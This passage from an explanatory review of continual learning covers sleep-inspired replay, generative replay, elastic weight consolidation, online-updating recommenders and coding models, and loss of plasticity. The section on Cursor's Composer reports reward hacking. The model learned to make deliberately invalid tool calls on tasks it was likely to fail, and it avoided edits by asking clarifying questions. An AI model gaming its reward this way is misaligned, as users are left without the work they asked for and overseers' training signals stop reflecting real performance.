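| Images | No sleep | Sleep after each task | Joint training |
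|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits | 19% | 48% | 98% |
| Clothing | 20% | 42% | 88% |
| Small colour photographs | 19% | 45% | 72% |
| Digits, then clothing | 47% | 61% | 90% |

A network that correctly classifies only the last two of ten categories scores at most 20%, so without sleep these networks had forgotten almost everything about the first eight. Sleep closed between a third and a half of the accuracy gap between these networks and those trained jointly, on all ten categories at once.

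Part of this recovery displaced new learning. In a test with photographs of 200 bird species, a network learned 100 species and then the other 100. Without sleep, it correctly identified 5% of images from the old group and 95% from the new one. With sleep, the figures were 63% and 45%. The average rose only from about 50% to 54%, so sleep mainly shifted accuracy from the new group to the old one.

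Someone who learns a list of words in the evening tends to remember it better after sleep, whereas these networks usually got worse at their most recent task after sleep. They behaved more like people when they had only partly learned a single task. Sleep could then greatly improve their accuracy without new examples, but it did not help once they had learned the task well.

Storing a few old images often works better than sleep alone. When Tadros and colleagues kept 0.75% of the old images and mixed them with the new ones, accuracy reached 80% on digits and 55% on clothing, but only 39% on colour photographs. Adding sleep raised these figures to 86%, 68% and 58%. With a more sophisticated rehearsal method, sleep raised accuracy on digits from 66% to 78% when the network could store 100 old images. With 2,000 stored images, accuracy was about 93% with or without sleep. Sleep is therefore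 most useful when a developer has few or no old examples.

Other methods also work without old examples. One, orthogonal weight modification, allows only weight changes that should barely affect the answers to old tasks. It reached 77% on digits and 58% on clothing, well ahead of sleep, but only 34% on colour photographs.

### Several tasks before one sleep phase

The networks in the 2022 study slept after every task, whereas a person learns many things during a day and sleeps once. *Not Just After One* (Bazhenov, Delanois and Krishnan, 2026) tested a schedule closer to the human one by training networks on two to five tasks in a row and then running a single sleep phase. It used the same algorithm and three collections of digits, clothing and small photographs as the 2022 study.

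Each new task made the network forget earlier ones almost completely, but the single sleep phase recovered a significant part of the lost accuracy. Some early tasks recovered as well as or better than later ones. Changing the order of the tasks changed the accuracy on individual tasks but not the average. Bazhenov and colleagues conclude that forgetting depends more on how much the tasks interfere with one another than on how long ago the network learned them.

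Average accuracy after sleep fell as the number of tasks rose. The fall was gradual for digits and clothing, but for photographs accuracy dropped sharply between two and three tasks and then changed little. Some decline is inevitable, because a network has to distinguish four categories with two tasks and ten with five. A network that remembered only its last task would average about 50% with two tasks and 20% with five. The falling average therefore doesn't mean that old memories had become unrecoverable.

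Sleep weakened most of the weights and strengthened only a few. This resembles down-selection, the version of synaptic homeostasis in which less useful synapses weaken most. But the resemblance is weak evidence about the brain, because the result partly follows from the rule. Most pixels in images of digits are usually dark, so when a unit in the next layer fires, most of its input units are likely to be silent, and the rule lowers their weights.

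Training on more than one task before sleep resembles a human day more than sleeping after every task does, but the network forgets far more than a person would. A person who studies French in the morning and chemistry in the afternoon still knows most of the French by bedtime. The network loses nearly all its ability on the earlier task before sleep begins, and sleep then restores some of it. The network has no counterpart to the hippocampus that could hold the day's learning separately until sleep.

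### A model with two kinds of sleep

In 2022, Singh, Norman and Schapiro published a model that includes a hippocampus and alternates between two sleep stages. In the NREM-like stage, the hippocampus and neocortex are closely linked, and the hippocampus helps the neocortex reproduce recent memories accurately. In the REM-like stage, the neocortex moves more freely among the memories it already holds, most of them older. Alternating between the stages allowed the model to learn new information while keeping old knowledge. This is a form of interleaved training in which the new and old material both come from inside the model.

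According to the notes that accompany its code, *slp rep cat*, the model can learn without outside input. When it settles on a memory, the synapses in use temporarily weaken, making the memory unstable until another eventually replaces it. At the same time, inhibition rises and falls, which exposes weak points in the memory. The model compares its activity when the memory is stable with its activity when the memory starts to break down, and changes the weights to make the unstable activity more like the stable activity. Only connections in the model's cortex change during sleep, so any improvement afterwards comes from them.

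The 2022 model differs from Sleep Replay Consolidation, which strengthens and weakens connections according to which units fire together. It uses a memory's stable form as the correct answer, so it can measure an error without a teacher. It builds on earlier models by Norman and colleagues. *REM refines and rescues memory representations* describes how, in those models, changes in inhibition during REM sleep identify damaged memories so that the network can repair them, and also push competing memories further apart.

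The idea that the stages have different roles is still speculative, since mice replay both recent and older memories within NREM sleep. The hippocampus and neocortex may also train each other. In the model described in *A complementary learning systems model of how sleep moderates retrieval practice effects*, the neocortex trains the hippocampus during sleep, strengthening links between memories with related meanings.

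### From small images to language models

The tests of Sleep Replay Consolidation are small by current standards. The network for handwritten digits has about 2.4 million weights, whereas a large language model has billions. For the colour photographs and birds, Tadros and colleagues first passed the images through frozen layers trained on other pictures. Sleep changed only the later layers, so these results don't show whether it can protect a whole network.

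The method also needs tuning. For each dataset and network design, the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects settings, to find the firing thresholds and scaling factors that gave the best accuracy on the training images. A developer who no longer had the old images would struggle to tune the method this way, even though its main attraction is that it does not need them.

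Newer versions use stored examples again. According to *Phasor Agents* (2026), Kubo and colleagues extended the algorithm in 2025 to recurrent networks, in which activity can loop back to earlier units, and retention improved further when they added a small store of old examples. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) describes another recent method whose noisy sleep phase trains only on stored examples. The paper also proposes replacing the separate sleep phase with replay in units the network isn't currently using, while the rest keep working.

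Nobody appears to have demonstrated noise-driven sleep in a large language model. Several systems from 2026 use the word "sleep" for something else. Behrouz and colleagues train a language model on text it generates and use distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. In *SCM* (2026), sleep strengthens some links in a graph of stored concepts and then weakens every link by 20%. *Learning to Forget* (2026) compresses or discards entries in the model's stored context. Neither *SCM* nor *Learning to Forget* tests whether noise can recover old knowledge from a language model's weights.

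Text may also be a harder case than images. The average of many digit images is a blur that still shows roughly where the strokes fall. The closest equivalent for text would be words drawn at random in proportion to their frequency, which would lose the word order that carries much of the meaning. That loss may matter less than it seems, since Golden and colleagues found that uniform noise worked about as well as noise matched to past activity. But their network had to retain only two tasks, while a language model would have to recover a vast number of overlapping facts and skills.

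## Networks that rehearse examples they generate themselves

A developer who wants a network to keep its old abilities can store old examples and mix them with the new ones. If the old examples are private, or the developer received the trained model without its training data, the network can instead generate imitations of the old examples and rehearse those.

### Random inputs and recorded answers

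In 1995, Anthony Robins proposed a simple method called pseudorehearsal. Before the network learns anything new, a program feeds it random inputs and records its outputs. Each input-output pair is a sample of how the old network behaves. The program then mixes these pairs with the new material, so the network rehearses its old outputs as it learns new ones. Robins later related the method to theories of how memories consolidate during sleep.

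The two-weight network shows how much depends on the inputs. After it had learned item A, its weights were (0.5, 0.5). Training on item B then reduced its answer to A from 1 to 0.5. If each random input is either 0 or 1, there are four possible pairs:

| Random inputs | Recorded output | Effect when mixed with B |
|---|---:|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | None |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | None, so the answer to A still falls to 0.5 |
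| (1, 0) | 0.5 | Conflicts with B, whose correct output is 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | Protects A |

The last pair works because it happens to be A itself. Random values often produce such a match when there are only two inputs, but an image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and random values for them look like static. In *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017) found that rehearsing random noise with recorded answers did not reduce forgetting in tests on digit images.

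### A generator that imitates old examples

Shin and colleagues replaced the noise with realistic imitations. Their system has two parts: a solver, which performs the task, and a generator, which learns to produce images like those the solver has seen. The generator trains against another network that tries to tell its images from real ones. When a new task arrives, training has four steps:

1. The old generator produces imitations of earlier images.
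2. The old solver labels them.
3. A new solver trains on a mixture of these images and real examples of the new task.
4. A new generator trains on the same mixture, so that it can later imitate both the old and the new images.

The new solver's training makes this sum as small as possible:

r × error on new examples + (1 − r) × disagreement with the old solver on generated examples

The developer sets r between 0 and 1. A higher value favours the new task.

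This method, called generative replay, worked almost as well as replaying the real images when a network learned the ten digits two at a time. To test how well knowledge could be passed on, Shin and colleagues also trained one classifier on real digits and then four more in succession, each using only images and labels generated by the system before it. The first classifier was 98.81% accurate and the fifth was 98.56% accurate.

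The method did worse on photographs of house numbers, and Shin and colleagues acknowledge that it depends heavily on the generator's quality. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a good generator can be hard to train, especially when the data are complex or arrive in stages.

### Telling a cat from a cow

van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020), in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*, examined when replay is necessary and how good it has to be. They give the example of a network that first learns to tell cats from dogs, and later cows from horses. An easy test tells the network which pair an animal belongs to, so it only has to choose between two answers. A harder test requires it to choose among all four animals. It then has to tell a cat from a cow, although it never saw the two together during training.

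The researchers compared generative replay with several other methods on the ten digits, again learned two at a time. Two of these, elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence, discourage changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Another, learning without forgetting, trains the network to keep giving its old answers to the new task's images. All the methods prevented forgetting in the easy test. In the hard test, only generative replay enabled the network to learn all ten digits.

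The network needed surprisingly little replay. In the hard test, it still outperformed every method without replay when it saw only one generated image for every 128 real ones. Accuracy fell only moderately when the researchers shrank the generator until it produced poor images. They suggest that keeping an ability is much easier than learning it. To check this, they reset the network's weights before each new task, so that it had to relearn all the old digits from generated images. A small number of images, or poor ones, was no longer enough.

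This version did poorly on harder problems. In one, the network learned 100 tasks, each with the pixels of the digit images scrambled in a different fixed pattern, and its accuracy dropped rapidly after about 15 tasks. In another, it learned 100 categories of small colour photographs, ten at a time. Generative replay did worse than no protection against forgetting, even when the researchers told the network which group of ten categories each photograph came from.

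### Replaying features instead of pictures

Van de Ven and colleagues looked to the brain for a solution. When people picture something, the image does not travel all the way back to the retina, so perhaps a network does not need to regenerate every pixel either.

A photograph in these tests consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). The network's first layers reduce it to 1,024 numbers that describe its visual features. The researchers trained these layers beforehand on a similar collection of photographs and then froze them. The generator therefore only had to imitate features, which they expected to be much easier than imitating pictures. They also built it into the main network, as a set of backward connections. Replay works like this:

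1. The program picks an old category at random.
2. It draws 100 random numbers from a range that the network has learned to associate with that category.
3. The backward connections turn these numbers into a set of features. During this step, the program switches off some of the units, using a different selection for each category.
4. A saved copy of the old network assigns a probability to every category it knows.
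5. The current network trains on these features and probabilities, along with real photographs from the new categories.

Step 4 is a form of distillation. If the generated features could belong to either a cat or a dog, the old network might give a probability of 0.6 to cat and 0.4 to dog. Training on both probabilities does less harm than training on the label "cat" alone.

On the 100 scrambled-digit tasks, this method combined with synaptic intelligence averaged 90.4% accuracy. Earlier researchers had reported about 82% for synaptic intelligence alone and about 70% for a version of elastic weight consolidation. When van de Ven and colleagues added and removed the parts of their method one at a time, replaying features had the largest effect.

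The photographs remained difficult when van de Ven, Li and Tolias (2021), in *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers*, repeated the hard test, in which the network had to choose among all 100 categories. The network scored 8.0% with no protection, 9.2% with ordinary generative replay and 21.5% with the brain-inspired version. Adding synaptic intelligence raised the last score to 34.4%, still well below the 54.1% from training on all the categories together.

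### Protecting the weights that matter

Elastic weight consolidation needs no old examples, real or generated, once training on the old task has finished. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, based it on evidence from mice. When a mouse learns a skill, some dendritic spines grow and stay enlarged for months, even as the animal learns other things. If researchers selectively shrink those spines, the mouse loses the skill. Kirkpatrick and colleagues therefore made a network's important weights harder to change. While the network learns task B after task A, training minimises:

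total loss = loss on B + Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

The loss on B is the network's error on the new task. The rest is a penalty, which Σ adds up over all the weights:

- **wᵢ** is the current value of weight i, and **wᵢ\*** is its value at the end of training on A. Because the difference is squared, moving a weight twice as far costs four times as much.
- **Fᵢ** measures how much the weight matters for A. The program estimates it from how strongly a small change in the weight would affect the probabilities the network gives for A's examples.
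- **λ** sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights. They expected this to leave room for new learning because a large network probably has a set of weights near the old one that also suits B.

In the two-weight network, both weights matter equally for A, so F is the same for each. If F and λ are both 1 and the loss is half the squared error, training on B ends at the weights (0.25, 0.5). The network's answer to A is then 0.75 instead of 1, and its answer to B is 0.25 instead of 0. This protects A better than ordinary training does, but gets neither answer right, although the weights (0, 1) would get both right. The penalty applies to each weight separately, so it doesn't account for how raising weight 2 could make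 up for lowering weight 1.

Elastic weight consolidation can work well in larger networks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained one on a series of scrambled-digit tasks, and its errors increased only modestly as the tasks accumulated. Protecting every weight equally left the network unable to learn the second task properly. They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, where a total score of 10 meant at least human level on every game. With ordinary training the total stayed below 1, while agents with elastic weight consolidation learned to play several games. These agents also rehearsed stored stretches of recent play, so the penalty was not their only form of memory. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting on altered digit images but slightly impairs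 new learning.

### Generated replay against stored examples

van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, compared these approaches with the plainest one, which stores some real examples and replays them. Here it could keep 100 images from each category:

| Method | Digits, choosing among all ten | Photographs, told which group of ten | Photographs, choosing among all 100 |
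|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No protection | 20% | 61% | 8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 21% | 76% | 8% |
| Ordinary generative replay | 90% | 71% | 10% |
| Brain-inspired replay | 94% | 79% | 26% |
| Stored examples | 89% | 76% | 38% |
| Joint training | 98% | 79% | 50% |

The researchers prepared the early layers for the photographs somewhat differently than in the 2020 study, which may be why ordinary generative replay now did better than no protection in the easier photograph test.

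Elastic weight consolidation nearly matched joint training when the network was given the group each photograph came from. When the network had to choose among all the categories, the method was almost useless, even on digits. It can preserve the ability to tell 0 from 1 while the network learns to tell 2 from 3, but neither task involves telling 1 from 2. Replay puts 1s and 2s in the same training batch, so the network can learn the difference.

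With digits, generated examples worked at least as well as a small store of real ones, and the results were far above the 48% that Tadros and colleagues reached with noise-driven sleep on a similar test. With photographs, stored examples did clearly better in the hardest test. Saving space is also a weak reason to generate examples at this scale; privacy and missing data are better ones. The 10,000 stored photographs would take up about 31 megabytes, while the methods with a generator used up to three times as many weights as the others.

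Van de Ven, Li and Tolias used generators in a way that doesn't need replay. They trained a small generator for each category and classified a new image by finding which generator was most likely to have produced it. This method scored 49.6% on the 100 categories of photographs. An ordinary classifier trained on examples from the same generators scored 33.8%, so a lot of what the generators had learned did not reach the classifier through the examples. The drawback of the method is that it has to check every image it classifies against every category.

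More recent generators have narrowed the gap with real data. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay*, worked with a model that controls a robot arm by predicting both the video its camera will record and the movements the arm should make. Given only a written instruction for an old task, such a model can generate a complete imaginary attempt, with video and movements. The researchers taught it four series of ten simulated tasks and measured its average success rate at the end:

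| Training | Average success |
|---|---:|
| New tasks only | 12.5% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.3% |
| Replay of generated attempts | 70.4% |
| Replay of corrected generated attempts | 92.7% |
| Replay of real demonstrations | 94.6% |

In the uncorrected attempts, the model didn't stop when the task was complete, so the arm wandered or picked the object up again. The generated movements also gradually stopped matching the generated video. To correct this, Fang and colleagues used a second AI model to cut each attempt at the point of completion and discard failures. They then ran the movements in a simulation of the robot alone and kept the attempts that best matched the video. Much of the improvement therefore came from checks outside the network, including one example per task marked by hand.

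### How far this resembles dreaming

Generative replay resembles dreaming in that its material comes from inside the system and need not match anything that happened. The hippocampus may work this way too. Shin and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers created a false memory in mice by stimulating memory traces in the hippocampus. Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias point to evidence that the brain's replay doesn't simply reproduce experience, and suggest that replay may consist of samples from a learned model of the world.

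The network resembles the sleeping brain less in how the process is controlled. People supplied the labels the network used to learn its first categories. Engineers decide when one task ends and another begins, how many examples to generate, and how much the old tasks count. The program picks old categories at random, whereas activity in the neocortex influences which memories are replayed in the brain. Engineers also set the objective in advance, which is for the network to keep giving its earlier answers. A sleeping brain has no comparable objective that specifies what it should learn.

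These networks also have no sleep phase. They train on generated examples and real new ones in the same steps. Their replay serves a different purpose, too. Much of the replay in the sleeping brain concerns recent experience and seems to strengthen new memories, whereas a network using generative replay generates examples only of older tasks, to keep what it learned from them from being overwritten.

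Van de Ven and colleagues note that their method also lacks the sequences of activity found in the brain's replay. This may matter less for human memory than it appears, since Niediek and colleagues found no sign that concept cells replayed a story in order. Dreams may not be the right comparison either, because vivid dreams are most common in REM sleep, while most of the evidence for replay comes from NREM sleep.

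The 2020 study likens protecting weights, as elastic weight consolidation does, to the stabilisation of individual synapses, and replay to the slower reorganisation of memories across the brain. Combining weight protection with replay gave the study's best results on both of its harder problems.

### Errors that build up

A network trained on a generator's output can miss rare material even if the generator has learned the right proportions. Suppose a generator has learned that one flower photograph in 100 shows a rare species, and it produces 100 pictures to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them shows the rare species. In that case, the successor can't learn the species from those pictures, and neither can any later network trained only on the successor's output.

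Generators also make mistakes, and networks trained on their output learn those mistakes as if they were real data. Zverev, Koepke and Henriques (2025), in *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond*, trained image generators on real photographs of flowers and then, in each later round, on pictures generated in the round before. The pictures became less like the original photographs, and classifiers trained on them became worse at recognising real flowers. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) counts this kind of decline as forgetting, so by that definition replay can slowly cause the forgetting it is supposed to prevent.

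This is usually called model collapse, and its speed varies. Shin and colleagues found almost no loss after four handovers, but they used digits, which are simple. Errors can grow more in longer or more complex material. In *World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays* (2026), another study of robots, the main obstacle was that generated video deteriorated over long sequences.

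The standard remedy is to keep some real data in every round. Suppose, as a simplification, that each round adds one unit of error and keeps a fraction of the previous round's error equal to the share of generated data. With no real data, the error grows by one unit every round without limit. With 10% real data, it levels off at 10 units, and with 50%, at 2 units.

Real systems are less predictable. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but that accumulating real data can reduce it. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), human data can prevent collapse, but a small fixed share may not be enough, and the amount required is larger than earlier work implied. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) describes conflicting results: in some studies a small proportion of synthetic data did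 serious damage, while in others training on a mix of real and synthetic data avoided collapse completely.

This remedy is harder to apply to continual learning. Studies of collapse usually add fresh real examples of the material the generator is imitating. A network that has finished learning cats and is now learning cows receives real pictures only of cows, so nothing corrects its imitations of cats. To correct them, the developer would have to keep some real pictures of cats, which generative replay was meant to avoid.

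There are ways to partly avoid this. Fang and colleagues generated the attempts for each task once, soon after the model had learned it, and kept reusing them, so the model never rehearsed copies of copies. *Continual Learning of Diffusion Models with Generative Distillation* (2023) studies image generators that remove noise step by step. The new model learns to match the old model's estimate of the noise, instead of learning only from its finished pictures. This slows the build-up of errors.

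A sleeping brain may face a similar risk when it trains on its own activity. But people see and hear many of the same faces, places and words again after waking, which gives them a chance to correct a memory that has drifted. In most of these experiments, the network doesn't see another real example of an old category until the final test.

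## Commercial systems that keep updating while people use them

A program that recommends videos or advertisements gets real examples of its common cases all day, as users click on some items and ignore others. Some companies use these responses to update the program's weights while people are using it.

### From a click to a new weight

In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) describe a recommender that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, built to update while people use it. They argue that language and the appearance of things barely change over centuries, while a user's interests can shift within a minute.

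The model has two kinds of weights. Each user and each item has its own embedding, a list of numbers that the program looks up by ID. Layers shared by all users then turn the embeddings and other information into a prediction, such as the probability of a click. The embeddings make up most of the model, which is often several terabytes in size.

A user's action changes the weights in five steps:

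1. The system records what it knew when it showed the item, including the IDs of the user and the item.
2. A separate log records what the user did, such as clicking on the item or liking it.
3. A program called a joiner matches the two records. Someone may take days to decide on a purchase, so the joiner moves records that have waited a long time from memory to disk.
4. The matched records become a training example, with the user's action as the correct output. People ignore far more items than they click on, so the system trains on only a sample of the ignored ones and corrects its predictions to allow for this.
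5. A training copy of the model learns from the example and later sends its new weights to the serving copy, which makes the recommendations.

The training copy sends changed embeddings about once a minute. An update with 100,000 changed embeddings is about 400 megabytes. The shared layers change more slowly, so the training copy sends them once a day, when few people are using the system. These two speeds look a little like the fast hippocampus and slow neocortex, but each click trains the embeddings and the shared layers at the same time, and the embeddings don't train the shared layers.

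Liu and colleagues used a public record of seven days of advertising clicks to test how much the interval between updates matters. They trained a model on the first five days, then split the last two into pieces and tested the model on each piece in turn before training it on that piece. The score is the percentage chance that the model ranks a clicked advertisement above an ignored one, so guessing would score 50.

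| Time between updates | With updates | Without updates |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

Updating every five hours gained 0.24 points, updating every hour gained another 0.12, and updating every half hour added only 0.02 more. Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, but they didn't test intervals shorter than half an hour in this experiment. In a live test on one of ByteDance's own advertising models, online training improved the score by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. They don't explain why this gain was so much larger, or how old the comparison model's weights were.

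Other companies have shortened the delay further. *Ekko* (Sima, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes a Tencent recommender that serves over a billion people a day, and reports that it delivers new weights in 2.4 seconds, where earlier systems took dozens of minutes. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) describes a way to avoid most of this weight transfer. The machines that serve recommendations use no more than a fifth of their processor capacity, so they can train a small set of added weights themselves.

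### Coding models that learn from their users

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has used its customers' behaviour to retrain two of its models several times a day. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor is now part of SpaceX and that the tool became Grok Build in November 2026.

The first of these models, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning, with a simplified example of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance that the programmer will accept is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

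0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. Each weight update must be calculated from suggestions made with the current weights, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can calculate the next update. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

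The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Training seems to have mainly taught the model when not to make a suggestion, because these two changes leave the number of accepted suggestions almost the same. For example, if users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would now accept about 25 of 79, and rejections would fall from 75 to 54.

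In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, an agent that writes and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that a full cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights, tests the new version and releases it if it passes. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

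The reward also had loopholes. Composer uses commands called tool calls to read files or run programs, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer was penalized for failed attempts but not for invalid calls, so it learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not changed the reward.

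Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users, who need working code and react when they don't get it. This advantage depends on how well the reward measures what users want, and a programmer may not notice for months that an accepted edit was bad.

Cursor's "real-time" training is periodic retraining on a very short cycle. The company has also used customers' data on a larger scale and a slower schedule, to help train Grok 4.5. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reported that the model was released in July. Cursor says the training data included trillions of tokens on how programmers work with agents.

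### Why these systems can afford to forget

A recommender predicts what people will do next, so discarding data on what they liked two years ago does little harm. Monolith deletes the embeddings of users and items that have been inactive for a set period and never creates embeddings for those that appear only a few times.

Monolith can lose recent learning too. ByteDance saves a copy of the training weights once a day, so when a machine fails, the system loses up to a day of that machine's updates. With 1,000 machines and a 0.01% chance that any one of them fails on a given day, this happens about once every ten days. If the system has 15 million daily users, each failure affects about 15,000 of them. Liu and colleagues expected to need more frequent copies but found almost no loss of quality with daily ones.

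The design also limits interference. Two users with separate embeddings share only the later layers, so a click by one can't change the other's embedding. Many older recommenders saved memory by letting some IDs share an embedding. When Liu and colleagues made about 8% of the users and 3% of the films in a public ratings dataset share embeddings, the model's predictions got worse. As in the two-weight network, learning about one item disrupted what the model had learned about another that used the same weights.

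The shared layers could still forget. In McClelland's example, a network forgot about robins because its new training data included only penguins. But a recommender with millions of users receives more examples of the common cases every minute, so its new data also work as rehearsal.

Composer probably also benefits from this, since programmers ask for many of the same things every day. Rarely used skills are more likely to be lost. If hardly anyone uses an old programming language, few examples will refresh Composer's knowledge of it, and Cursor would notice the loss only if its tests covered that language. A general chatbot has far more knowledge that people seldom ask about.

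### Testing updates and undoing them

OpenMLSys' *Model Update* describes the usual way to release new weights for a recommender. Engineers test a saved version on stored data, keep training it if it fails, and send it to the serving machines only once it passes. The process can take from several minutes to hours. Cursor includes a similar test in its five-hour cycle, but the company discovered Composer's growing tendency to avoid edits through monitoring.

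Ekko delivers new weights in 2.4 seconds, which leaves no time to test them fully first. It monitors the quality of its recommendations and restores earlier weights if it detects a harmful update, but some users will already have received bad recommendations by then.

Undoing an update is also harder when others have followed it. Suppose a burst of fake clicks reaches a recommender at noon and engineers notice at one o'clock. If they restore the weights from just before noon, they also remove everything the model learned from genuine clicks in that hour. To recover that learning, they have to filter out the fake clicks and retrain on the rest. Sleep gives the brain a pause from new input, but it leaves no copy of yesterday's synapses to restore if the night's changes do harm.

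### Networks that become worse at learning

Testing and rollback protect against updates that immediately make a system worse. They can miss loss of plasticity, a slower problem in which a network still performs well but becomes less able to learn. Unlike catastrophic forgetting, it harms performance on new tasks.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated it with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They took 1,000 categories and gave a network two at a time, such as cats and houses, then stop signs and school buses. For each pair, they trained the network on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and then tested it on 200 new ones. Between pairs, they reset the weights leading into the final layer and kept the rest. They never tested the network on earlier pairs. Later pairs were no harder on average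 than earlier ones, so falling scores would mean the network was getting worse at learning.

The networks scored up to 88% on early pairs. By the 2,000th pair, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no intermediate layers. This happened at every reported learning rate, although some networks improved for a while first.

A second experiment is more troubling for anyone who plans to retrain a model periodically. The researchers trained a network to recognize 100 categories of photographs, adding five at a time while continuing to train it on the earlier categories. At first, it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same images, but it began to fall behind after 40 categories, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Continuing to train on old material can prevent forgetting, but it did not preserve this network's ability to learn.

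The problem can also occur when conditions stay constant. A simulated four-legged robot spent about 3 million time steps learning to walk on a floor that never changed. Its performance then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every attempt.

### Inactive units and growing weights

Dohare and colleagues found that many units in the networks that lost plasticity had become inactive, and others had become too similar to one another to add much. In many networks, a unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If training changes a unit's weights so that its input is negative for every example, its gradient is also zero, and gradient descent can't reactivate it.

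The weights also tended to grow. A step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.5 by 2% but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%, so the same training can have less effect on a network with large weights.

One remedy, L2 regularisation, moves every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. With it, the network kept improving on the ImageNet pairs for at least 5,000 tasks. A method called Shrink and Perturb, which also adds small random changes to the weights, worked well too. Some popular training techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the loss of plasticity worse.

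The best results came from the researchers' own method, continual backpropagation. It uses ordinary gradient descent but occasionally replaces a unit that contributes little. It measures each unit's usefulness as a running average of this product:

size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

The program gives the least useful unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit has no effect on the network's answers at first. A new unit would immediately count as useless by this measure, so the program protects it from replacement for a fixed number of updates. In the experiment with 100 categories, the program replaced only about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates, which was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity.

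Monolith may get a similar benefit as a side effect, because it deletes old embeddings and creates new ones as users and items come and go. Its shared layers are not replaced in this way.

### What later studies found

Dohare and colleagues switched tasks abruptly, which may exaggerate the loss of plasticity. Liu and Mou (*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, 2026) made the changes gradual, for example by training on a mixture of two tasks and slowly raising the share of the new one. Their networks lost much less plasticity. Liu and Mou point out that real change is often gradual too. For example, the word "sick" has come to mean "cool", but people still understand the older sense.

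Language models can also lose plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding embeddings, on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens per stage. At the end of each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it improved, and discarded the copy. All the models eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese, though the effect was fairly small and often came after a period of improvement. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when trained on all eight languages mixed together.

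Larger models held out longer, roughly according to this formula:

stages before decline = 0.000013 × (number of weights)^0.827

Doubling a model's size therefore lets it train on about 77% more tokens before it starts to decline. A model with a billion weights would start to decline after 360 stages, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For 70 billion weights, the formula gives about 60 trillion tokens, three times the upper end of the range that Krishnamurthy gives for training a language model. This is a long extrapolation from models of at most 314 million weights, but it suggests a large model could go through many rounds of retraining before the problem became serious.

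The cause of the loss of plasticity is less clear than the 2024 study might suggest. In one of the models, more than 95% of the units in one layer became almost inactive. But a smaller model lost more plasticity even though its number of inactive units didn't keep rising, and growth in the weights didn't consistently match the decline in plasticity either. Prakash, He and colleagues, in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, propose that by the time a new task begins, few directions remain in which changing the weights would usefully change the error. *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as unknown.

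Resetting a network to random weights restores its plasticity but erases everything it has learned. In tests on continued pretraining, *FIRE* (2026) found that fully reset language models could not outperform models that had already lost some plasticity. A useful remedy for a language model therefore has to change only some of the weights or change them only slightly.

### How this compares with sleep

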